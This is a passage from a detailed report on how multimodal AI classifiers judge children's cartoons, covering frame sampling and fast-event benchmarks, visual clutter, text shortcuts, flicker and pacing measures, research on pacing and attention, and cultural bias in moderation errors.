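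Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed check of what frames show, using *Moment-Video*, a set of 1,000 videos with one question each about a brief event. They marked the start and end of 609 events in 300 of the videos. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, so the formula gives it a 54% chance of being sampled at one frame a second. Two reviewers looked at the frames and found only 42–44% of the events properly visible. Some frames fell within an event but didn't show it clearly or missed the change that mattered.

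Liu and colleagues also shuffled the frames to test how much their order mattered. Qwen3.6-27B's overall accuracy fell from 27.3% to 19.4%. Its accuracy on counting questions fell from 21.4% to 11.0%, but on questions about whether something happened it stayed about the same. A classifier should therefore lose little accuracy from frames being out of order or far apart when it is looking for something recognisable in one picture. It could lose more on a rule such as "flag dangerous acts without consequences", which depends on what happens next.

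### Tests built around fast events

Most general tests of video understanding reveal little about fast scenes, because a model can do well on them with very few frames. *Video-Index* (2026), a study of many such tests, found a median gain of 2.1% when Qwen3-VL-8B's sampling rate rose from one frame every four seconds to two frames a second. *DIVE with GRT* (2025) attributes this kind of weakness to test questions that often concern slowly changing content.

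*FPS-Bench* (Choudhury, Dandurand and colleagues, 2026) measured how many frames a second a person needs to see to answer each question about a video. A person watched the video at one frame a second, then at higher and higher rates until the correct answer was unmistakable. The lowest rate that worked is the question's minFPS (minimum frames per second). Questions in Video-MME, one of the most widely used tests, have an average minFPS of 0.1, or one frame every ten seconds. The 1,000 questions in FPS-Bench all need at least 4 frames a second, and the average is nearly 7.

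People answered 72.2% of the questions in *FPS-Bench* correctly. GPT-4o got 31.8%, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 30.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.9%. These scores are close to guessing, which would give 25% with four options or 20% with five. The exact guessing rate is in some doubt because the supplement lists the same overall scores for a version with a fifth option, "none of the above".

Missing frames cannot fully explain the gap. Choudhury and colleagues report that neither slowing the videos down nor sampling more frames closed it. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall steadily as questions required higher frame rates, and was lowest on questions that required around 7 frames a second. In the supplement, no model scored above 34% even on events that a person can confirm from a single frame.

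FastBench, published in October 2026, gives a somewhat better picture of newer models. It has 306 questions about sport, games, wildlife and other fast-moving subjects. The model receives the video one second at a time, as in a live stream, and has to answer correctly and at the right moment. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 50.7% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 46.7%.

More frames clearly helped here. The smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B improved at nearly every step:

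| Frames a second | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 38.6% |
| 8 | 40.5% |
| 16 | 43.8% |
| 24 | 44.6% |
| 30 | 42.1% |

The drop at 30 frames a second comes from limited memory. The test let models keep the equivalent of 120 full-HD frames, which covers a minute of video at 2 frames a second but only four seconds at 30. On questions about something that had already happened, accuracy fell from 46.2% at 24 frames a second to 37.5% at 30. A classifier with a fixed token budget faces a similar trade-off between frame rate and the length of video it can keep.

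The table overstates how much a higher frame rate would help with a typical question. Hu and colleagues discarded every question that a model could answer correctly at 2 frames a second, and human reviewers then removed others that didn't need a higher rate. This is a sensible way to build a test of fast events, but it guarantees that models will score poorly at low frame rates.

### Frames that contain the answer

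To distinguish missing evidence from evidence the models failed to use, Liu and colleagues had two reviewers check the exact frames each model received in a 300-video sample. At 8 frames a second, the frames showed 90–97% of the necessary events. For the four open models in this check, the reviewers judged the evidence sufficient to answer between 278 and 291 of the 300 questions. The models answered only 21–32% of those questions correctly.

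People who watched the videos scored 84% on a separate sample of 200 questions. The models' scores look especially low partly because the marking is strict. About three-quarters of the questions have no answer options, and a multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks it in every order of the options, so random guessing would score far below 25%. But strict marking does not explain why people did so much better on the open questions and on brief events generally.

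The models did make some use of the frames that showed important events. When Liu and colleagues removed those frames, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the 300 questions fell from 30.7% to 15.7%. The fairest test of extra frames used short videos, where no model reached its frame limit and only the sampling rate changed. Going from 1 to 8 frames a second raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points and Qwen3.6-27B's by 7.5 but lowered InternVL3.5-30B's by 2.5, so an operator cannot assume that sampling more frames will help a particular model.

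Giving a model more frames can make its results much worse. *LazySloth* (2026) reports tests on clips a few seconds long, short enough for a model to take in every frame. On one set of clips, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.0% at one frame a second and 11.5% with all the frames, while the newer Gemma 4 E4B's score hardly changed. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several open models, which did best at about 5 frames a second and worse at 15 to 25. It suggests that near-identical frames fill the model's input and dilute the useful ones. That fits the results, but on FastBench, where every question depends on rapid change, the best rate can be much higher.

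Some models barely use the video on ordinary tests. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) compared answers based on the real video with answers based on a black screen. For five models, the difference levelled off by the time the sampling rate reached 8 frames a second and did not increase at rates up to 24. Sparse sampling therefore cannot be the only reason the video contributed so little.

### Where the information gets lost

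*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (T V, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) looks for where models lose information about time. It distinguishes signals that never enter a model's internal representation from signals that enter but are overridden by the model's expectations. The REVEAL test covers 12 models, though not every model was tested on every part.

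One part of the test used scenes in which only the camera moved, and models had to choose among six movements, such as zooming in or panning left. Guessing would give 16.7%. The models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, and people scored 98%. To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the movement from the internal data of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With four movements to choose from, the classifiers scored 39% on the encoder's output, compared with 25% for guessing, and did no better at later stages. The encoder's output therefore held little information about camera movement, at least in a form that a simple classifier could read.

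Another part tested whether models can combine several frames. The researchers replaced each frame with four copies, each showing a different set of narrow vertical strips against black. People who watch the strips flicker past see the whole scene, and they kept 97% of their correct answers on questions about events over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74% to 8%, even at 24 frames a second. When the researchers placed the same four masked pictures side by side in one image, every model recovered most of its loss. This is good evidence that the models could handle the masked pictures but failed to combine them across time.

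Qwen2.5-VL-7B's weakness with quick scene changes comes partly from its design. Its encoder merges frames in pairs, almost as if it were averaging them, and does not compare one pair with another. The language model can compare the pairs afterwards, but only using what the encoder has kept. T V and colleagues could not inspect commercial models such as Gemini in this way, so the same weakness in those models may have a different cause.

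Models also make errors by relying on what usually happens. One model, shown a film of a burning candle in reverse, described the wax melting, although the candle on screen was growing back. The researchers also altered ordinary home videos, either by changing what was in the picture or by changing the timing, which they did by shuffling frames, mixing scenes and cutting out several seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91% of the picture changes but only 31% of the timing changes, while people detected 93% and 97% respectively. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 56% of the picture changes, up from 19% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but both detected only about 3% of the timing changes.

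This kind of error matters for quickly cut videos because a model may turn a series of separate shots into a smooth, plausible story. It might correctly report that Pip crossed the kitchen and reached the biscuits, but leave out what happened on the way. An operator who reads the explanation would have no reason to suspect a gap.

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme result. Its test, SpookyBench, has 451 videos in which every frame looks like random dots. A word or shape appears only in motion, because the dots inside it drift one way and the dots outside it drift the other. People identified 98% of the hidden content, while every model scored 0%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

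Unlike SpookyBench frames, cartoon frames show recognisable characters and objects, so a model that scores 0% on SpookyBench can still detect a lit stove in a cartoon. The models tested could not recover a shape from motion alone, but this result does not measure how many mistakes they would make on ordinary children's videos.

### What newer models have changed

The published scores on FPS-Bench, REVEAL and SpookyBench only cover models up to 2025, so they don't show whether later models do well on these tests. The 2026 results on other tests suggest real but incomplete progress. On Moment-Video, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 26.9% at one frame a second, 38.3% at five, and about 36.5% at higher rates. On FastBench, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 55.3% when it received 30 frames a second throughout, and 57.5% when the software raised the rate only during moments that people had marked as important.

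The scores of 29% on FPS-Bench and 57% on FastBench don't form a trend, because the questions and marking differ. Given these scores, it is unsafe to assume either that a current model performs at the level of guessing on fast events, as the older scores might suggest, or that the problem has gone away.

The way a service prepares the video can matter as much as the choice of model. Seed-2.0-Pro had the best score on Moment-Video, 39.6%, when its provider's own software processed the video. When Liu and colleagues instead supplied still frames, one per second up to 64, its score fell to 24.0%, below that of the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite. An operator who picks a model from a published ranking but prepares the video differently may get quite different results.

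Question answering also differs from classification in ways that make it easier in some respects and harder in others. A question about sparks directs the model to look for them, whereas a classifier has to notice the danger without a hint. But a classifier rarely needs to count wing beats or name a judo throw, and for many rules it needs only one clear frame, such as one of the stove.

### Fast motion, fast cuts and hard questions

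*Swift Sampling* found that the model LLaVA-OneVision did better on videos with more movement, which suggests that speed alone does not confuse models. The researchers sorted the videos in Video-MME by optical flow, a measure of how far the parts of the picture move from one frame to the next, and gave the model 32 evenly spaced frames from each video. It answered 57.7% of the questions correctly on slow videos, 59.1% on medium ones and 62.8% on fast ones.

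The researchers suggest that frames from a fast video differ more from one another, so evenly spaced frames cover more of the content. In a slow video, many of the 32 frames may be nearly identical. This explanation is plausible and fits their finding that their method of picking surprising frames improved results on slow videos but lowered them by 2.1 points on fast ones. However, they did not test it directly, and several other things could produce the same pattern.

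Length could account for much of the advantage of fast videos if those in the collection tend to be shorter. With the same model and the same even sampling, accuracy was 69.9% on Video-MME's short videos and 48.8% on its long ones. That difference is about four times as large as the one between fast and slow videos.

A model can score well on fast videos even if it perceives fast events poorly, because the questions may not depend on those events. By the FPS-Bench measure, a typical Video-MME question needs only one frame every ten seconds, so it probably isn't about the fast movement. For example, a model can name the sport in a fast video from a single frame. Rahman (2026) argues that models often get even questions meant to test an understanding of time right by using a single frame or guessing from the answer options.

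Nor does optical flow measure cuts. A camera that pans slowly over a garden moves every part of the picture, while a string of still drawings has no movement within any shot. Here are four scenes that could each appear in a five-minute cartoon, with the chance that at least one of 64 evenly spaced frames would show the danger:

| Scene | Movement | Cuts | Danger visible for | Chance of sampling it |
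|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pip races around the kitchen past a lit stove that is always in view | High | None | 1 minute | 100% |
| Still drawings change every second, and one shows Pip on the stove | None within a drawing | Many | 1 second | 21% |
| Pip sits at a table, and a match flares up | Low | None | Half a second | 11% |
| Pip calmly explains how to turn on the stove | Low | Few | 20 seconds | 100% |

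Frame sampling can easily miss the match, even though almost nothing moves, yet capture the fastest scene without difficulty. The calm explanation will be in the frames, but the model has to identify why it is unsuitable, and may need the transcript more than the pictures to do so. More frames would help with the drawings and the match but not with the explanation.

A controlled experiment in *Swift Sampling* shows that average movement reveals little about events. It used pairs of clips that were identical until an object in one of them suddenly changed direction. The average optical flow was nearly the same in both, at 0.197 and 0.199. Using optical flow to choose 8 of 128 frames caught the change of direction in only 12% of the clips, fewer than choosing evenly spaced frames did. It caught every hard cut, because a cut changes the whole picture at once.

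No comparable experiment isolates the effect of cutting on a model's accuracy. That would take several edits of the same events, with the same total length and questions but different numbers of cuts. REVEAL comes closest because its altered videos include cuts and mixed scenes, but it tested whether models noticed the alteration, not whether they still understood the events. The sampling formula predicts that models are more likely to miss shorter shots, and tests of brief events show that models often fail even when they receive the right frames. No one has measured how much each cause contributes to errors on quickly cut cartoons.

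## What do crowded, flashing or stylised pictures do to the judgement?

A multimodal model can miss a dangerous object that stays in view for a whole minute if the picture around it is crowded. In a busier version of Pip's cartoon, the lit stove might be a small blue flame behind dancing numbers, sparkles and a subscribe banner. Sampling more frames would not help much, since every frame would contain the same clutter. Busy pictures also matter because some parents and researchers think that flashing, fast-moving video is bad for small children whatever it shows.

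### How small details disappear

Many video models merge visual tokens before the language model processes them. LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-Video and InternVL all do this and still pass on thousands of tokens, according to *Unified Spatiotemporal Token Compression for Video-LLMs at Ultra-Low Retention* (2026), so researchers keep looking for ways to cut the number further. *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layout in which the model pools neighbouring tokens, averaging roughly four into one, to leave a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens per frame.

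Suppose Pip's flame is one-thirtieth as wide and as high as the frame. If it lined up with the original grid, it would nearly fill one token's square, but after pooling it would make up only about a quarter of the merged token. On a plain white cooker, the other three tokens would be almost identical, so the flame could still stand out. Among glitter and confetti, all four would differ anyway, so their average would reveal little about any one of them. This is a simplification, because tokens are lists of numbers, not patches of colour. The encoder also gives each token some information about the rest of the picture, so a model can sometimes recognise details smaller than a token.

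Some direct evidence on detail in children's videos comes from a University of Central Florida study, *Enhanced Multimodal Content Moderation of Children's Videos using Audiovisual Fusion* (Ahmed, Khan and Sukthankar, 2024). The researchers trained a classifier to sort cartoon clips into "malicious" and "benign". They built it on CLIP, an older OpenAI model that matches pictures with text but does not write answers. Accuracy was 81.5% when the encoder divided each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and 77.1% when the squares were 32 by 32. Nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/227, so the test set probably contained 227 clips, and the classifier got about ten more of them right with the smaller squares. This fits the idea that detail helps, but chance could produce a gap of this size.

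### Competition for attention

A language model combines information from different tokens through a calculation called attention. It gives each token a relevance score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Because attention weights add up to a fixed total, a striking object takes weight from everything else. Suppose exp(s) is 8 for the token with the flame and 1 for each of the other 195 tokens in the frame. The flame gets 8 ÷ 203, or 3.9% of the weight. If bright lettering covers 50 of the other tokens and raises their value to 4, the flame's share falls to 8 ÷ 353, or 2.3%. A real model repeats the calculation many times with different scores, so this arithmetic can't predict how often the model will make a mistake.

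Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, varied little besides clutter. They took 4,050 photographs that each showed one clear object, such as a dog or a vehicle, and used an AI image editor to add one to four others. People checked that the original object was still there and looked the same. Four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had to classify the original object.

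Accuracy fell as the number and size of the added objects increased. Objects that suggested a different answer, such as a birdcage beside a car, lowered accuracy most, while objects that suited the right answer did little or no harm. Writing the name of a wrong category on the picture also lowered accuracy, though less clearly. The original photographs were 224 pixels wide and the edited versions 1,024, which may have affected the comparison between them. But all the edited versions were the same size, so resolution cannot explain why four added objects lowered accuracy more than one did.

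Qwen3-VL's accuracy was close to zero when more than half of the visual features in its written reasoning belonged to the added objects, and above 97% when less than a fifth did. An operator might therefore be suspicious of an explanation that is mostly about balloons and stars. Bae and colleagues also told the models to identify the main object first and reason only from that, but this raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. In a safety classifier, the same instruction could make the model overlook the stove, because Pip is the main object and the stove is part of the background.

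Irrelevant pictures can interfere with a relevant one even when they don't share a frame. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took 9,052 questions that a model could answer from a single picture and added up to five irrelevant pictures to each. Across three open models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with one extra picture and 13.3 points with five. Five black pictures of the same size lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from what the pictures showed rather than the longer input.

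Qwen2.5-VL lost 13.1 points of accuracy with five extra pictures. Naming the right picture in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points, so the errors did not come simply from looking at the wrong picture. Removing the irrelevant pictures after the model had chosen the right one fully restored its accuracy. When Huynh and colleagues blocked the connections that let text tokens draw on the irrelevant pictures in the model's middle layers, 47% of the errors caused by distraction disappeared. The extra pictures had apparently changed how the model represented the question internally.

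A sampled video is a similar input, since the one decisive frame may arrive with 63 others. The effect on video could be smaller or larger, though, because frames from one cartoon belong to the same story and often help to explain one another, whereas Huynh and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that could not help.

No published study appears to have varied clutter alone in a child-safety task. That would take pairs of videos with the same events, sound and length, one plain and one with added stickers, lettering or background objects. Comparing naturally busy videos with naturally plain ones would not be enough, because they can differ in other ways too. In *CountQA* (2025), a test of how well models count objects, several leading models did slightly better on cluttered pictures than on uncluttered ones, probably because the cluttered pictures contained fewer objects to count (11.5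 on average, against 15.7).

Crowded pictures probably affect safety judgements, given the evidence from other tasks. *Robust Grounding with MLLMs Against Occlusion and Small Objects* (2026) reports that current models struggle to locate a named object in a crowded scene, where things are small and partly hidden. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added clutter in a controlled way and found that it lowered the performance of robot control models by as much as 34%. Operators cannot use either result to estimate the size of the effect on cartoons.

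### Answers that come from the words

If a model can't make out a picture, it can still write a confident answer based on the title, the transcript or the wording of the question. As described earlier, GPT-4o scored the same on brand safety with words alone as it did with pictures. This is especially risky for children's videos, because a title such as "Learn Numbers with Pip!" can make a harmful video seem safe.

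Most video tests offer their answer options in words, which may contain clues. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the words with pictures. In one of their tasks, a model watches a home video and chooses what happened just before or after an action. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.9% when the four options were written descriptions and 30.0% when they were sequences of frames, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Kimi-K2.6's score fell from 72.1% to 33.4%.

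Chakraborty and colleagues' test shows that a good score with written options is poor evidence that a model can match fine visual details. The drop doesn't prove that the models had been answering from the words, though. The picture version is harder, because its wrong options include the right frames in reverse order, and people scored only 44% on it. Gemini also sometimes described the correct option in its reasoning and then gave a different letter, a mistake that is less likely in a pass-or-flag decision. Easy written options don't fully explain the drop either, since Gemini still scored 71.5% after the researchers made the wrong descriptions harder to rule out. The researchers say that they do not directly address language shortcuts.

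Replacing pictures with captions can also make a task harder. Gemini had to predict how a stack of blocks would move. It scored 69.6% when the options were pictures and 45.1% when they were GPT-5.4's captions of those pictures. Classifiers that work from captions could lose accuracy in the same way, especially when frames are crowded.

A smaller experiment tested whether models report events that weren't in a video. The researchers made versions of 20 home videos with and without a brief moment, such as a shoe leaving someone's foot, and asked whether a still picture of that moment had been in the video. Gemini scored 58%, while people scored 80% and guessing would score 50%. Gemini also wrongly reported having seen the moment much more often than Qwen2.5-VL-72B did. Inferring missing events might sometimes help a safety classifier. A model that infers a burn from Pip's smoking tail would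 be right, but its explanation might describe a frame that it never received.

### Signs of harm that make a video harder to read

The Central Florida group began its work on children's cartoons before large language models were common in moderation. In 2023 Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, in *Malicious or Benign?*, listed eight features that they considered unsuitable for children aged 1 to 5:

| In the picture | In the sound |
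|---|---|
| Fast, repetitive motion | Loud music or noise |
| Scary or disgusting characters | Screaming or shouting |
| Hurting, killing or destruction | Explosions or gunshots |
| Obscene or indecent behaviour | Offensive language |

Annotators marked whether each feature was present and did not give an overall opinion. A clip counted as benign only if it had none of them. Breaking the judgement into simple questions probably made the labels more consistent. But it also made speed and loudness harmful by definition, so a cheerful song with a quick dance could end up in the same category as a shooting.

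The dataset consists of 1,875 ten-second clips from YouTube. The annotators marked 1,046 as benign and 519 as malicious, and the researchers excluded the other 310, which were anime or were neither cartoons nor video games. Only one person labelled each clip, although a repeat check on a random sample agreed more than 90% of the time. The researchers took 1,281 of the clips from channels they suspected of posting malicious videos, but at most 519 of those (41%) were marked malicious. A ten-second clip from a bad video may be harmless, so it is a weak basis for judging the whole video.

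The best of the three neural networks in the 2023 study used eight frames per clip and had an F1 of 0.83. This score probably measures how well the network recognised benign clips. Its published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with one another only if about 70% of the test clips counted as positive, which is close to the share of benign clips. A program that called every clip benign would have an F1 of about 0.80. If so, the network classified roughly four in ten of the malicious clips as benign.

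The 2024 version added sound, which raised accuracy from 78.4% to 81.5%, or about seven more correct clips out of 227. Labelling every clip benign would have given about 73%. Ahmed and colleagues cited videos that look harmless but sound disturbing as a reason for the work, yet they kept only clips whose pictures and sound were both malicious or both benign. The study therefore cannot show how well a classifier handles mismatched videos, where sound matters most.

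These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the listed features that people take as signs of harm probably also make a video harder for any classifier to interpret. Fast motion can put the decisive moment between two sampled frames, loud noise can keep speech recognition from picking up the words, and a grotesque character may not resemble anything the model learned to recognise.

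If so, a test made up mostly of calm videos would give an operator too much confidence. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of calm unsuitable videos but only 60% of busy ones. If a fifth of the unsuitable videos in the test are busy, its recall is

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.84, or 84%.

If three-fifths of the unsuitable videos on the actual service are busy, recall there is

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72, or 72%.

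A model could also make the opposite error, learning that noise and flashing colours tend to accompany harmful videos and then flagging lively but harmless ones. Without a controlled experiment, nobody can say which tendency is stronger.

Drawing style creates a similar difficulty. Ordinary cartoon animals talk, have enormous eyes and survive falls that would kill a real animal, so a rule against distorted bodies or impossible events has to allow for these conventions. Otherwise it can flag harmless videos, as the questioning system did with a cartoon pig that moved stiffly. As with clutter, no published experiment appears to have redrawn the same events in several styles to see whether the verdict changes.

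### Measuring flicker

Software can measure a video's visual intensity without understanding the video. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, has a YouTube analysis tool with a feature called *Attention Capture*. The feature relies on flicker, a measure of how quickly and strongly the picture changes from one frame to the next. Cuts, sudden movement and sharp changes of colour all raise it. The software examines every frame but ignores the sound and the meaning of what is on screen.

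The cartoon *Bluey* has a mean flicker score of 45,017. A video from the popular children's channel Vlad and Niki scores 430,858, nearly ten times as much. Common Sense Media does not explain the units or give a formula. A simple measure of this general kind would be

F = average over all t of Σ |I(t + 1, p) − I(t, p)|

where I(t, p) is the brightness of pixel p in frame t, and the sum covers every pixel. A drawing that stays still for a second contributes 23 zeros and then, at the cut, one large number. With this formula, a cut every second that changes each pixel by 120 units would give the same score as continuous motion that changes each pixel by 5 units per frame, although the two would look very different to a child.

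A multimodal model that receives one frame a second could not measure rapid flashing. A light flashing ten times a second could even look steady if every sampled frame showed it at the same point in its cycle. To judge whether a video is overstimulating, the model would have to rely on bright colours, crowded pictures and large differences between frames.

Flicker has the opposite weakness, because it reveals nothing about content. If Pip calmly explained how to light a stove, the score would be low. Common Sense Media compares flicker to a volume reading and leaves the question of suitability to a second step, which converts the scores into four levels with advice for each age:

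| Age | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Most appropriate | Most appropriate | Not recommended | Avoid |
| 3–5 | Appropriate | Appropriate | Limited, preferably with an adult | Occasional, with an adult |
| 6–8 | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate | Limited |
| 9–14 | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate | In moderation |
| 15 and over | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate | Generally appropriate, with firm limits |

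Even if flicker is measured objectively, the boundaries between levels are not objective, because they depend on evidence about what amount of flicker harms children of a given age.

### A model trained to recognise fast pacing

SRI, an American research institute, trained software to imitate human ratings of pace. Christensen, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *A machine learning model to automatically identify fast-paced online videos for children*, used 415 YouTube videos from the viewing histories of 47 children under three. In an earlier study, trained coders had rated a video as fast if it had rapid cuts or introduced new ideas more often than once every 20 seconds. They rated 73% of the original collection as fast.

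The software first measures movement with optical flow. It averages the movement in each pair of frames to get a series of numbers over time, then divides the series into short overlapping segments. The researchers trained a small neural network on three-quarters of the videos to match patterns in these segments to the coders' ratings, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with three random splits.

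When the model labelled a video fast, the coders agreed 85% of the time, compared with 72% by chance. When it labelled a video slow, they agreed 83% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. These are precision figures, and the researchers do not publish recall. But the proportions of fast and slow videos make it possible to estimate recall. Out of 100 videos, of which 72 are fast, the results would look roughly like this:

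| | Labelled fast | Labelled slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast according to coders | 69 | 3 | 72 |
| Slow according to coders | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The model would find about 96% of the fast videos but would also label about 43% of the slow ones fast. A parent looking for calm videos could trust most of its "slow" labels but would miss many calm videos. The model might also do worse on channels it wasn't trained on, because the random splits could put videos from the same channel in both the training and test sets.

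The model does not detect cuts directly, although cuts were part of the coders' definition. Christensen and colleagues argue that movement may matter to children at least as much as cuts. SRI's *Can AI help kids learn more from online videos?* describes plans to detect other attention-grabbing features, including bright colours and sound effects, and to study whether they are linked to children's development. For now, the software predicts whether an adult would call a video fast. Finding out whether fast videos are harmful would require experiments with children.

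### Does fast pacing harm children's attention?

The best-known experiment is small, with about 20 children per activity. In *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television* (2011), Lillard and Peterson randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to spend nine minutes watching a fast cartoon, watching an educational cartoon or drawing. The scene changed every 11 seconds on average in the fast cartoon, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and every 34 seconds in the educational one, *Caillou*. The children then did four tasks that tested executive function, the mental skills used to hold information in mind, resist impulses and plan. One task was to wait for a treat.

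The *SpongeBob* group did worse. Christensen and colleagues describe the difference as significant compared with drawing but only marginal compared with *Caillou*, which is the relevant comparison for pace. Even that comparison doesn't isolate pace, because *SpongeBob* is also full of impossible events, while *Caillou* is about a boy's everyday life.

In *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function* (Lillard, Drell and colleagues, 2015), the same laboratory tried to separate the effects of speed and fantasy. Two of the three studies again found lower scores after shows that were both fast and fantastical, including an educational one. In the third, 80 four-year-olds each watched one of four shows, which covered every combination of fast or slow and fantastical or realistic. Fantasy lowered the children's scores, but pace had no detectable effect.

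Arian Namazi and Sadeghi (2024), in *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention*, reviewed 15 papers with 1,855 children in all. Several of the experiments, including the 2015 one, tried to vary pace separately from the story:

| What the children watched | Children | Result for pace |
|---|---|---|
| *Sesame Street*, in fast and slow edits | 72, aged 4 | No immediate effect |
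| One story reading, with more or fewer cuts | 37, aged 4–7 | Fast version worse for shifting attention at 4, better at 6 |
| The same reading, with younger children | 70, aged 2–4½ | More switching between toys after the fast version |
| Two stories, each in fast and slow edits | 187, aged 3½–5 | No effect of pace alone; quicker responses after the fast realistic story |
| Four shows, fast or slow and fantastical or realistic | 80, aged 4 | No effect |
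| Four cartoons with the same combinations | 218, aged 4–7 | No effect |
| Two episodes of *Postman Pat* | 41, aged 3–4 | No difference in problem-solving |

Studies of pace and attention have produced conflicting results, and even a clear effect can be hard to interpret. A child who switches toys more often may be distracted, or may just be livelier. Arian Namazi and Sadeghi conclude that pace is unlikely to have an immediate effect on executive function, but that the evidence on attention is inconclusive.

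Dolan (2025), in *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources*, reports on a meta-analysis by Ashley Hinten, Damian Scarf and Kana Imuta. Across 19 studies with 1,431 children, pace had no statistically significant overall effect on performance just after viewing. Pace may still have a narrower effect, because attention and impulse control suffered more than planning and problem-solving in that analysis. Fantastical content lowered performance across 16 studies with 1,297 children, although the difference was not especially large and some studies found the opposite.

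Common Sense Media links very high flicker "strongly" to overstimulation and disrupted attention, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Common Sense Media's reference list includes the 2011 experiment but not the 2015 follow-up. SRI's summary of past studies also omits the 2015 result on pace, although its report cites that paper elsewhere. Researchers have usually defined pace by cuts or scene changes, so their results cannot show what flicker score is harmful.

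The evidence doesn't show that extreme pacing is safe either. The experiments measured performance shortly after a few minutes of television, and Christensen and colleagues knew of none on fast online videos. Studies of long-term viewing have linked fast programmes to later attention problems, but other differences between the families could explain the link. An operator could reasonably show parents a pacing score, or let them filter by it, without treating a high score as proof that a video is unsuitable. Blocking fast videos automatically would also remove a large share of what is available, because the coders rated almost three-quarters of the videos in SRI's source collection as fast.

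Fantasy has somewhat better experimental support as a cause of short-term effects, but a rule based on it would be even less practical. Dolan counts talking animals as fantastical content, which would cover *Bluey*, Pip and a large share of cartoons. Researchers don't apply that definition consistently. One of the 2015 studies used *Arthur*, a series about a talking aardvark, as its realistic show.

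## Why can culturally specific material lead to biased decisions?

A classifier can make more mistakes on videos from one culture than on videos from another, even when it applies the same written rules to both. Extra false positives make children from that culture lose access to harmless videos in their own language or about their own customs, while extra false negatives leave them less protected than other children. These mistakes can come from speech recognition, the model's training data, the policy, or the labels people give the videos.

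### One festival video in two versions

In this invented example, a family films a four-minute video of its village's harvest feast. The grandfather says a blessing and cuts a goat's throat, which is in view for several seconds. The neighbours cook and share the meat, and the children dance. Everyone mixes a local dialect with English, which linguists call code-switching. Parents in the village consider the video suitable for children of seven and over, most of whom have been to the feast.

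A second version is the same except that an older cousin holds the knife up to the camera and says in dialect, "Now you try it at home." No parent in the village would want a child to watch that. A classifier for this audience should therefore pass the first version and flag the second, but it could easily do the opposite.

Speech recognition might turn the dialect word for "blessing" into "bleeding". The model would probably flag the first version because the video shows a knife and the transcript contains "bleeding". The software might also drop the cousin's sentence because it doesn't recognise the words, and the model could then pass the second version.

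Even with a perfect transcript, the model may misinterpret a video if its training data included too little about the culture. If the data contained few pictures of village feasts but many news pictures of animal cruelty, the model could mistake the slaughter for cruelty. If the cousin used a slang word for the knife that rarely appears in writing, the model could fail to recognize the invitation.

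The policy can cause a mistake even when the model understands everything in the video. A rule against showing the killing of animals may seem obvious to someone who buys meat in a supermarket, but it would block videos of an ordinary family event in the village. An exemption for traditional ceremonies would fix that, but it would create a new problem by also covering the cousin's invitation, which is part of the ceremony.

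Finally, the operator may pay people in another country to label the videos. Some of them might mark the first version as cruelty. Others might know that the feast is traditional but not understand the dialect, and mark both versions as suitable. A model fine-tuned on these labels will learn the same mistakes. If the operator uses the labels as a test instead, a classifier that repeats the mistakes will score higher than one that avoids them.

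Mistakes in the transcript or in the model's understanding are mistakes of fact, such as whether the cousin said the sentence. The policy also depends on a judgment about what is suitable for children. A parent in the village and a policy writer abroad could agree about everything that happens in the first version and still disagree about whether a seven-year-old should see it.

### Calculating an error gap

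One way to define bias is as an error gap, meaning the difference between two groups of videos in the false-positive rate (the share of suitable videos flagged) or the false-negative rate (the share of unsuitable videos passed). Suppose an operator tests a classifier on 1,000 videos in English and 100 in the village's dialect, using labels from parents who speak each language:

| | English | Dialect |
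|---|---|---|
| Suitable videos | 900 | 90 |
| Suitable videos flagged | 36 | 18 |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 20% |
| Unsuitable videos | 100 | 10 |
| Unsuitable videos passed | 15 | 4 |
| False-negative rate | 15% | 40% |

The two error gaps are

false positives: 20% − 4% = 16 percentage points

false negatives: 40% − 15% = 25 percentage points.

The problem would be hard to see in the overall accuracy, because the dialect makes up such a small part of the test. Accuracy is 93% for all 1,100 videos and 95% for the English ones alone.

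The false-positive and false-negative rates are both higher for videos in the dialect, which suggests that the model interprets those videos less accurately. If the false-positive rate were higher and the false-negative rate lower, the model might just flag videos in the dialect more readily.

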